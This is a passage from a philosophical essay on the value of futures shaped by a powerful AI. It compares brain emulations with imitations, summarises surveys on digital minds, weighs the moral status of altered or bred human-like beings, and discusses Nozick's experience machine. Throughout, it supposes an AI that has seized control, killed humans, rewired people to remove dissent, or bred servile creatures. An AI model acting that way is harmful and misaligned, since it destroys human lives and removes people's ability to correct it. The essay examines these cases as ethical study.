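All of these arguments concern machines that reproduce what happens inside a brain, whereas the machines in Case F (hollow simulations) reproduce only its outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, the language model would probably make up something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

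Behaviour is usually good evidence that another human is conscious. When a man with a broken leg cries out, the simplest explanation is that he is in pain, because his body works like ours and pain makes us cry out. The same reasoning applies in part to an emulation, whose cries have the same kind of internal causes as his. It doesn't apply to an imitation that cries out because people in its training data did so in similar situations, since the copying explains the cry whether or not the imitation feels anything.

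People are also easily swayed by language. Seth observes that some people think language models are conscious, but he knows of nobody who thinks this about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which works in a rather similar way but doesn't talk.

An AI that wanted to create a human-like population with as few computing resources as possible would have good reason to build imitations of people rather than simulate their brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, one person's 86 billion neurons would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025. A language model that can play thousands of different characters fits on a small fraction of that many chips.

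A powerful AI could no doubt run emulations with far fewer resources, but even without that improvement, Greenblatt's trillionth of the universe would be enough for an enormous number of them. So the outcome depends more on what the AI wants than on what resources it has. Imitations wouldn't be enough if it wants particular people to continue, but they would be if it only wants conversation or applause, and then the electricity used to run an emulation's internal processes would be wasted.

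The AI might also begin with emulations and then simplify them to save computation. It could replace one circuit after another with shortcuts that gave nearly the same output, until little was left except a system for producing suitable speech. This resembles Chalmers's thought experiment, but each replacement changes the system's organization, so his argument doesn't show that the experiences would survive.

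Investigators would have to look inside the system to detect the change. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness. One is a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised parts of the system at once. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. As Seth notes, they assumed computational functionalism and said their conclusions depended on it. The list could therefore help a functionalist judge which simulated minds were conscious, but it could not persuade Seth or Tononi that any of them were.

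Researchers have also begun to test whether a model's reports about itself depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a language model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The concept was not in the text the model was reading, so the model could not have got the answer by imitating a conversation. A model could have this ability without having experiences, but tests like this are more informative than asking a chatbot whether it has feelings.

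### How far brain emulation had come by 2026

Nobody has come close to emulating a human. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a working model that fits both. The table's neuron counts are approximate, and most of its other entries come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring that researchers have mapped | What the models can do |
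|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain and nerve cord | Predict some responses, such as feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | Simulate detailed pieces of cortex, partly from inferred wiring |
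| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Test whether computers can handle the scale, using simplified neurons |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording neural activity is further behind. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

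In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported the company's claim that this was a complete emulation. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons with roughly 50 million connections. The virtual fly finds food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and eats. But the brain model sends only a few signals, such as those for turning and speed, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. Vision has little effect on what the fly does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

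In September, Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and their partners presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and some viewers worried that the flies were suffering. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. The model in the Beat Saber demonstration had learned one track, could not play any others, and made little use of what it saw.

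Mineault explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength of each connection, its delay or the electrical properties of each cell. The model behind Eon's fly started with the same settings for every neuron and scaled every connection by a single constant found by trial and error, so it is remarkable that it reproduces any behaviour.

The missing information also matters for case B. An AI that scanned the brains of people it had killed would have the brains' structure but no recordings of their activity. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. A very capable AI might solve it. If it didn't, it would have to guess the missing details, perhaps by adjusting its model of a brain until the model talked like the person. The result would be somewhere between an emulation and an imitation.

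### What experts and the public expect

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for well-being, including conscious brain simulations as well as conscious AI systems.

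The median participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that digital minds capable of experience were possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone would eventually create them. The median estimates for their creation were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. In line with the distinction between emulations and imitations, participants thought brain simulations were the most likely type to be capable of experience, although they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

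These figures probably overstate how widely experts accept digital minds, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study the subject. They warn that people who consider digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented. However, *AI and Consciousness* mentions a 2024 survey of a wider group, 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100.

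*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of the American public. The survey used nationally representative samples of 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, followed by a supplementary survey of 1,099 later in 2023. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it.

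The public survey results suggest how people might react to a simulated population, though they are not evidence about whether machines are conscious. A fifth of the public already thought the chatbots of 2023 had feelings, so many people would presumably believe the same of imitations that remembered personal details about them. Others would deny that even a faithful emulation felt anything.

### One population at three probabilities

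If theories of consciousness stay in dispute, people will have to judge these outcomes without knowing whether the simulated beings are conscious. Suppose an AI keeps 10 billion simulated people when it could have kept 1 billion biological people instead. Each biological person would have an ordinary good human life, which again counts as 1, and each simulated person has an equally good life if they are conscious. Three observers might assess the simulated population as follows, assuming for simplicity that imitations are never conscious and that emulations are conscious only if functionalism is true.

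- The first is 90 per cent confident in functionalism and has seen records proving that the population consists of detailed emulations, so puts the chance that they are conscious at 90 per cent.
- The second has seen the same records but is only 50 per cent confident in functionalism, and so arrives at 50 per cent.
- The third is also 50 per cent confident in functionalism but has seen no records, and thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the AI built emulations instead of imitations. That makes 5 per cent.

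| Chance that they are conscious | Expected value of the simulated lives | Better than 1 billion biological lives? | Expected harm if the lives are as bad as good lives are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 billion | Yes | 9 billion |
| 50% | 5 billion | Yes | 5 billion |
| 5% | 0.5 billion | No | 0.5 billion |

Ten billion simulated beings have a higher expected value than a certain billion people whenever the chance that the simulated beings are conscious is above 10 per cent. But the expected value doesn't show how much depends on whether beings made in this way are conscious. They were all made in the same way, so if one of them lacks experience, the rest probably do too. At 50 per cent, the likely result is either 10 billion people or none. Someone who thinks it especially important that humanity should not vanish altogether might prefer the certain billion even at 90 per cent.

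The last column bears on a different practical question, which is how the AI should treat the simulated people. Suppose it is making them miserable, and that stopping this would use resources that could otherwise support 100 million good lives. Even at a 5 per cent chance that the simulated people are conscious, the expected harm is five times as great as the loss of those good lives. The third observer can therefore insist that the AI treat them well while refusing to accept them as a substitute for living people.

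### Findings that would change the probabilities

The easiest fact to establish would be whether a population consists of emulations or imitations. Anyone with access to the system could check whether it had parts corresponding to a brain's neurons, and whether disrupting those parts had the effects that brain damage has in people. For the third observer, proof that the beings were emulations would raise the probability that they are conscious from 5 to 50 per cent.

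Emulating animals could test Seth's claim that a brain's functions are inseparable from its biology. The claim would look weaker if emulated flies and mice with no model of metabolism learned, slept and recovered from injury as the real animals do. If the emulations kept failing until researchers added one biological detail after another, that would support Seth's claim.

Studies of living brains can also provide evidence against particular theories of consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, in 256 people who looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The researchers did not find the lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts, and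 they mostly did not find the burst of activity that the rival theory predicts when an image disappears. The results refuted neither theory, but they gave both less support than their defenders had hoped.

Surgeons might one day replace part of a volunteer's brain with silicon and ask whether anything had changed. The answer would do little to settle whether silicon can support consciousness, although this seems the most decisive experiment. If the volunteer reported going blind, the chips would have failed to do the neurons' job. If the chips did the job perfectly, the volunteer would report that everything looked normal, because the organization that produces the report would be the same as before. Chalmers says that he would come out of such an operation more convinced than ever, but a sceptic would expect him to say exactly that. Similarly, the members of a society of emulations might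 write moving accounts of their inner lives and resent anyone who doubted them, but people on both sides of the debate would expect this whether or not the emulations were conscious.

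## What simplified human-like beings would lack and what they would be owed

The beings in case C (altered humans) and case D (bred creatures) would almost certainly be conscious. The concern in these cases is that an AI could remove much of a human mind and still leave someone who felt pleasure and pain.

Three questions about such beings are easy to confuse: what others owe them once they exist, how well their lives go, and whether making them wronged anyone. The answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a couple might have a child only to secure an inheritance, which is a bad reason, but the child could still have a happy life and would have the same rights as any other child.

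### What an AI might remove

An AI whose only goal was approval would have reason to remove dissent but might leave memory and reasoning alone. If it also aimed to save resources, it might remove much more.

| Capacity removed | What the being could no longer do | What it might still have |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Plan ahead, weigh evidence or follow an argument | Pleasure, affection and play |
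| Memory | Learn from the past or see its life as a story | Enjoyment of the present |
| Dissent | Refuse, complain or want things arranged differently | Full intelligence on every other subject |
| Curiosity | Ask questions for their own sake | Comfort and company |
| Lasting relationships | Keep a friend, or raise a child over many years | Pleasant meetings with strangers |
| The wish for novelty | Tire of anything | Satisfaction with the same day, repeated for ever |

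Losing one of these capacities need not reduce what others owe someone. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories. He could still hold a conversation and enjoy crossword puzzles, but minutes later he would not remember having met the person he was talking to. Hardly anyone would say that his doctors owed him less than they owed their other patients. People disagree more about what we would owe beings who had lost nearly everything on the list, or who had never had it.

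### Degrees and thresholds of moral status

On a graduated view, a being with richer mental capacities has a higher moral status. On a threshold view, all beings whose capacities exceed a certain level have the same status. The philosopher John Rawls compared this equality to points in a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside the circle as the centre is.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, makes sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, the threshold for moral status. Tormenting a cat for fun is wrong for the cat's own sake, so the cat must have moral status. He thinks the same reasoning covers any being that can feel, and that the status is never trivial. For instance, the wish to keep a pretty bird in a cage doesn't outweigh the bird's interest in flying. Any bred creature that could enjoy or dislike its life would qualify. He is also attracted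 to the more controversial idea that only persons who understand their own lives as a kind of story have rights. Rights protect an individual's most important interests from being sacrificed for the general good. A creature with no memory might then have substantial moral status but no rights.

Peter Singer thinks similar interests deserve similar weight, so a bred creature's pain would count as much as a similar pain in a human. But in a 2009 paper he proposed replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view, in which moral status depends on cognitive ability in both humans and other animals.

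Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) gives a two-tier account of the wrongness of killing. Everyone above a certain level of mental capacity is equal. Below that level, the wrongness of killing an individual depends on how strong its interest in staying alive is, which depends partly on how closely memories and plans connect it to its future self. A creature with no memories or plans would have only a weak interest in its own future, so killing it painlessly would be less wrong than killing one of us.

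Singer and McMahan accept that their views also apply to people born with the most severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan finds this disturbing, and thinks part of the solution is to treat animals much better than we do. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability and cannot speak, rejects the comparison with animals. She argues that philosophers who make it often know very little about the people they are describing. Sesha loves music and forms deep attachments, which a test of reasoning would miss. Kittay thinks moral standing comes from belonging to a network of human relationships, not from the ability to reason. She argues that everyone is some mother's child, and that a mother cannot care for her child properly in a society that treats the child as worth less than others.

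McMahan replies that a relationship gives special reasons to the people in it, but not obviously to strangers. Kittay can answer that strangers were once children too, and owe to other people's children what they would expect for themselves and their own. Her view gives strong protection to altered humans, since they still have parents, friends and children. Its implications for creatures that an AI grew in tanks are less clear. If they cared for one another's young, they would have the kind of relationships that matter on her view, but perhaps not with us.

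The disability debate is about real people, whom nobody simplified or designed for a purpose. It bears on cases C and D only because any explanation of why people with cognitive disabilities matter also affects what we should say about other beings who cannot reason much. Many philosophers who base moral status on rational capacities extend it to infants and to people with severe cognitive disabilities by also counting potential. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) explain in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that a being might qualify because it will have or once had the relevant capacity, or because of its essence or the group it belongs to.

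| What gives a being moral status | Altered humans who can no longer reason | Bred creatures who never could |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience (DeGrazia) | Substantial status | Substantial status |
| Cognitive ability, by degrees (Singer) | Depends on the abilities they have left | Depends on the abilities they have |
| Two tiers (McMahan) | Probably the lower tier | The lower tier |
| Reason, including past or potential reason | Full status | Uncertain |
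| Human relationships (Kittay) | Full status | Uncertain |

Where reasonable theories disagree, Schwitzgebel and Garza advise people who create minds not to do anything that would be heinous under a widely held theory. Beings of uncertain status still present a dilemma. If we treat them as equals, we might let five people die in a fire to save six beings whose lives mattered much less, but if we don't, we might enslave or kill our equals. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend not creating beings whose claim to human-like status is unclear. An AI that bred creatures halfway between dogs and people would violate this advice, however kindly it treated them.

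### Why equal respect does not make up for the loss

Someone can grant bred creatures full moral status without welcoming a world that contains only them. If an infection caused every child from now on to be born deaf, those children would have the same moral status as hearing people, but eventually nobody would be able to hear music. Spending a great deal to prevent the infection would make sense. Similarly, the victims of Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus, who lose the ability to reason, could keep all their rights, and the virus would still be one of the worst disasters in history.

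Moral status determines how individuals should be treated, but it doesn't rank possible futures. Suppose a few thousand unaltered people outlived an AI's rule and found a billion simplified human-like creatures that it had bred in its offices. If the creatures have full moral status, the survivors would be wrong to kill them to make room for humans, and would have to feed them and treat their illnesses. The survivors could still decide not to breed any more.

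### Parfit on drab lives

A large enough number of simplified beings might seem to make up for what each one lacked. If a good human life again has a value of 1, ten billion such lives have a total value of 10 billion. If a bred creature's mildly pleasant life is worth 0.01, a trillion creatures have the same total. An AI that used a trillionth of the universe's resources to keep 10²⁰ of them would produce a total value of 10¹⁸, a hundred million times the humans' total.

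The claim that the larger population would therefore be better is an instance of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the view that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members had lives barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit asks readers to imagine lives of this kind that are painless but drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes".

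Parfit argues that adding up small goods can mislead even within one life. He imagines a choice between another hundred years of the highest quality and an endless life of muzak and potatoes. Every day of the endless life would be worth living, so its total value would eventually exceed that of any finite life. Parfit would still choose the hundred years, because no amount of muzak and potatoes could make up for losing the best things in life. He suggests that the same may be true of populations. If nobody could understand Mozart or love another person deeply anymore, the change would be for the worse, no matter how many contented creatures it created.

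The main reply is that the decline could happen in small steps. Suppose each step lowers everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent and doubles the population. Taken alone, each step looks like an improvement, or at least not a disaster. But after 459 steps, quality of life is less than 1 per cent of what it was at the start. Anyone who thinks the final population is worse than the first has to reject at least one step, and it seems odd that a 1 per cent loss could matter more than any number of additional people.

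Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defended a strong form of lexical superiority, the idea that some goods are better than any amount of certain lesser ones. He also argued that we can often compare such different goods only roughly, so things need not get worse at an exact step. Other philosophers accept the conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that it isn't repugnant in itself, since some versions don't seem repugnant at all.

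Parfit's argument is also weaker against creatures who are ecstatic instead of drab, such as the ones in *AI 2027*, who are excited all day. It applies to them only if we count understanding, love and achievement among the best things in life, and not just intense pleasure.

### Yudkowsky on values with one part missing

Parfit's drab lives lack nearly everything that makes life good. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that losing just one of those things might be enough to ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. A second mind values the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has actually done so. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky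 isn't sure that the third mind is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks the human desire for novelty is a product of our evolution that other intelligent minds need not share. An AI with a fixed goal would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, then keep doing whatever had worked best. Such an AI could breed creatures that never tired of anything. They would not feel that their lives lacked variety, and the loss would be obvious only to someone who valued it.

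Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and stories he could never understand. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the three most important human qualities, and he writes that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these. By that standard, it would be a much smaller loss if simplified beings lacked our talent for mathematics than if they felt no sympathy for one another.

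In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace questions whether value is so fragile. She points out that these examples come from someone writing a list of values by hand and leaving one out completely, as a person describing a face that way might forget the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different mistakes, and usually produces something very much like a face. An AI that learned human values from examples might likewise be slightly wrong about everything and still create a wonderful utopia, though not the best one. People might also correct its mistakes if it gained influence slowly enough.

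A commenter on Grace's post replied that the comparison with faces may not hold once an AI pushes its values to the limit. A system that searches very hard for the outcome that scores best on a flawed model tends to find the model's errors. The creatures in *AI 2027* could be such an error. They may look human enough to satisfy the AI's drives even though it has removed everything those drives don't require. Grace's hope that people could correct the AI doesn't help here either, since the AI already has control in cases C and D. She agrees that imperfect values would then be a big problem, but doubts they would destroy all the value of the future.

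A future that is very unlikely to arise by chance can also be fairly easy to reach on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, as Forethought observes in *Convergence and Compromise*, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that they don't consider the AI that lacks only boredom a plausible outcome, because engineers skilled enough to give it every other human value could almost certainly have added boredom too. They use the example to show that sharing most of our values isn't enough to make an AI safe, which follows if everything else depends on the missing value.

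### Beings designed to want what serves their maker

An AI might also give these beings a new desire, such as a longing to do whatever the AI finds useful. Philosophers have mostly discussed this idea in terms of humans making robot servants, but most of the arguments apply equally well to an AI making human-like beings.

In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen defends the practice. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people of flesh or metal to order, and considers its buttons one by one.

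1. The first makes an ordinary person, much as a fertility clinic helps to do. Petersen sees nothing wrong with that.
2. The second makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Parents already try to bring up children like this.
3. The third makes someone who enjoys helping people more than anything else. If evolution produced such people, nobody would think it wrong to give birth to one.
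4. The fourth makes someone who finds clean, folded laundry as delightful as we find a fine meal.

Petersen thinks it is surprisingly hard to say why anyone who allows the third button should forbid the fourth. The launderer had no earlier wishes for anyone to override. Petersen answers the objection that this would be an unfulfilling life with John Stuart Mill's test, on which the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by those who know both. A launderer who had also seen Shakespeare might well prefer laundry, in which case the test would favor laundry.

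Petersen's defence in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) covers only beings who want to serve from the start. He calls it uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that the person would have rejected. On his view, makers could not own the beings they designed to serve, or force one who had lost interest in laundry to continue. If people stopped wearing clothes, makers might have to provide dirty washing for the launderers to clean.

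Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with an example from Douglas Adams's fiction, a talking cow that wants diners to eat it. If the cow has the same mental capacities as the diners but considers its life less important than their dinner, they argue, it lacks self-respect and its creators are to blame. Petersen himself thinks making such a cow is probably wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza extend the objection to a robot butler who would die to save his owner from a 1 per cent risk of death, and who endorses all the owner's political opinions. The butler is very close to a creature who approves of everything an AI does.

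Schwitzgebel and Garza find a third example harder to judge. A conscious space probe wakes up wanting to dive into the Sun for the sake of science, and does so joyfully. Its mission is worthwhile and it isn't anyone's inferior. They compare it with a second probe that grows up among robot parents, considers other ways of life, becomes a solar scientist and freely chooses the same dive. The two probes think and feel almost alike at the end, but only the second has had a chance to question its values. They conclude that anyone who makes a being capable of reflecting on its values owes it that chance.

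Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that the problem with willing servants is where their desires come from. The servants he considers are as intelligent as humans, happy, free to leave and never required to do anything immoral. But they want to vacuum only because somebody else wants a clean room, and all their other desires depend on someone else's in the same way. Bales thinks such a being hardly governs itself. He compares the servants with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who gladly buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see, though she, unlike them, has at least some wishes of her own.

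A defender of Petersen could answer that nobody was worse off, because the servants would not otherwise have existed. Bales replies that an action can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm, but he still wrongs her. In another example, which Bales takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer that life to none, but the couple have clearly done something terrible.

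This answer is convincing if autonomy matters apart from happiness, but otherwise a joyful servant has no complaint. Petersen admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here", and Bales worries he may be imposing human standards on beings who don't need autonomy the way we do.

The objections also get weaker as the servant gets simpler. Petersen points to retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching things, and says it would be unkind to stop them from fetching. Bales agrees that breeding labradors doesn't violate their autonomy, because they have many desires of their own and respect for an animal with their mental abilities requires less. So an AI could avoid the charge of creating servile people by making beings closer to dogs. It would then violate Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice against making beings of uncertain moral status, unless it simplified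 them so far that their status was no longer in doubt.

### Learning to want less

Hill's deferential wife may have learned to want what her circumstances allowed. Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what a person can get through a process the person doesn't control or notice. He contrasts this process with deliberately changing one's character, as when someone works at enjoying a simple life. Adaptive preferences are a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a government could improve its score by narrowing people's options until they wanted less.

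Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see that things could be different. Nussbaum concludes that we should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are satisfied. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings. Altered humans who approved of everything would lack several of these capabilities, however satisfied they were.

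Critics worry that this lets comfortable outsiders dismiss what poor women say they want. This worry is weaker in case C, because nobody would have to guess where people's approval came from if there was a record of the AI changing their brains.

The idea is harder to apply to case D, because bred creatures never had wider wishes to lose. Nussbaum's later work ties the standard for a flourishing life to what is characteristic of a species. Altered humans are still human, so they have lost something that belongs to a human life. But if bred creatures are a new species, sitting in an office and approving might be characteristic of it. Petersen makes a similar point about Aristotle's ethics, which might condemn engineering humans away from their natural function but would allow a laundry robot to flourish by doing laundry.

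### Wolves, dogs and people who were already alive

Comparing the *AI 2027* creatures to corgis raises the question of who, if anyone, was harmed when wolves became dogs. Dogs descend from ancient wolves that split from other wolves at least 15,000 years ago. The change took many generations, and no individual wolf turned into a dog. Each animal was born with its own nature and would not have existed if its parents had mated differently. People have harmed a great many wolves, but mainly by killing them and taking over their land, which breeding dogs didn't require.

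A breeder can do wrong even if no particular dog could have been better off, as with the climate policies Shiller discusses. Pugs often struggle to breathe because breeders chose flat faces when they could have produced healthier dogs. Petersen accepts this kind of argument. He allows that it may be wrong to press the laundry button instead of one that would make a happier sculptor, and he defends making the launderer only if the world can also contain the sculptor.

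The AI in *AI 2027* kills the humans as well as creating creatures with far narrower lives to use the planet, so even Petersen's defence of designed servants would not excuse it. The people it killed have the strongest complaint. If Bales is right, the creatures may also have a complaint about how it made them, but their existence doesn't make the killing any worse for the dead.

Altering a living person is different, because the change affects someone who already has wishes. Bales cites a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two academics. Ann is naturally industrious. Beth isn't, but she is thriving in her own way until the dean has her hypnotised into sharing Ann's priorities. The two women now work equally hard, but only Beth has been wronged. Altered humans are in Beth's position, while bred creatures are more like Ann.

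If people ever regained control from the AI, they would have to decide whether to restore altered humans who were content and didn't want to change back. Philosophers have debated a related question about dementia. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He argued that doctors should respect the wishes such a patient expressed while competent, even if she had asked them not to treat later illnesses. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should protect the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and no longer has those wishes. Dworkin's view supports restoring the altered humans, at least if they would have wanted it before they were changed. Dresser's gives more weight to their present contentment, although restoring someone's mind is much easier to defend than letting a happy patient die.

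## The experience machine and the value of a simulated life

An AI that wanted people to be contented could control what they perceived without altering their minds. An emulated novelist could keep winning prizes, and an emulated widower could come home to his wife. If such people were conscious, their lives might feel wonderful, but how good those lives were would depend partly on whether anyone had read the novels and whether the wife was more than an image.

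### Nozick's argument

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be finishing a great novel or getting to know a new friend while you floated in a tank. You would pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. You wouldn't know about the tank while you were inside. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and he expected readers to refuse.

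Nozick was arguing against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. The best-known version is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The machine would give people better experiences than they would have outside it.
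2. Most people would still refuse to plug in for life.
3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that such contact really is valuable.
4. So two lives could feel exactly the same from the inside, and one could still be worse than the other.

The third step is open to challenge, because something isn't necessarily valuable just because most people value it. Many people care about wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake.

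Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. First, we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, we want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought there would be no answer to the question of whether someone after years in the tank was brave, kind or witty. He therefore called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine would limit us to a human-made reality, cutting us off from anything deeper.

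Nozick then imagined more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine could turn you into the kind of person you wanted to be, and a result machine could produce in the world whatever your efforts would have achieved. He was most disturbed that the machines would live our lives for us.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject with an example that involves no machine. He wrote that we would not want our children to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected. Critics would only pretend to admire their work, and the families who seemed to love them would detest them. The children would feel happy, but they would want the admiration and love to be real.

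None of this implies that life in the machine is worthless. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* calls it a misconception that Nozick thought such a life would be the worst one. He asked whether it would be the best life, and set aside comparisons with lives of torture. Even if he is right that it would not be the best, people in an AI's simulation might have lives well worth living.

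### How the scenario changes people's answers

Most philosophers side with Nozick. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* later considered whether the survey should instead have asked if entering would be rational, since people might refuse out of fear or habit.

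Researchers who varied the scenario got very different answers. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers tried to write a version free of irrelevant influences, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill.

| Scenario | Participants | Preferred the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 version (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
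| Already in a machine; real life is in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in a machine; real life is as a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | About 24 students | 50% |
| Already in a machine; real life is simply very different (De Brigard) | About 24 students | 59% |
| A stranger has spent half his life in a machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 55% |
| Short version of Nozick's machine (Hindriks and Douven) | Survey participants | 29% |
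| A daily pill that makes life almost wholly pleasant (Hindriks and Douven) | As above | 53% |
| A machine for one person (Weijers) | 140 American adults | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines (Weijers) | 101 American adults | 68% |

In De Brigard's 2010 study, students imagined a man coming to their door and explaining that somebody had connected their brain to an experience machine by mistake. They could return to their real life, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased. Unsurprisingly, only 3 of 24 students wanted to return when their real life was in a prison. The version with a real life in Monaco is more informative, because half the students stayed in the machine even though they would have had wealth as well as truth outside it. With a group this small, the figure for students in general could easily lie between 30 and 70 per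 cent.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates the bias with a study in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about a tenth accepted a free swap. The same bias would presumably make people reluctant to give up the life they have, whether or not it takes place in a machine.

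To reduce this bias, Weijers compared seven scenarios in surveys of first-year marketing and philosophy students (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports that removing distractions from Nozick's version raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12. Acceptance rose 12 points more in the last version, where the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither choice would simply preserve the status quo.

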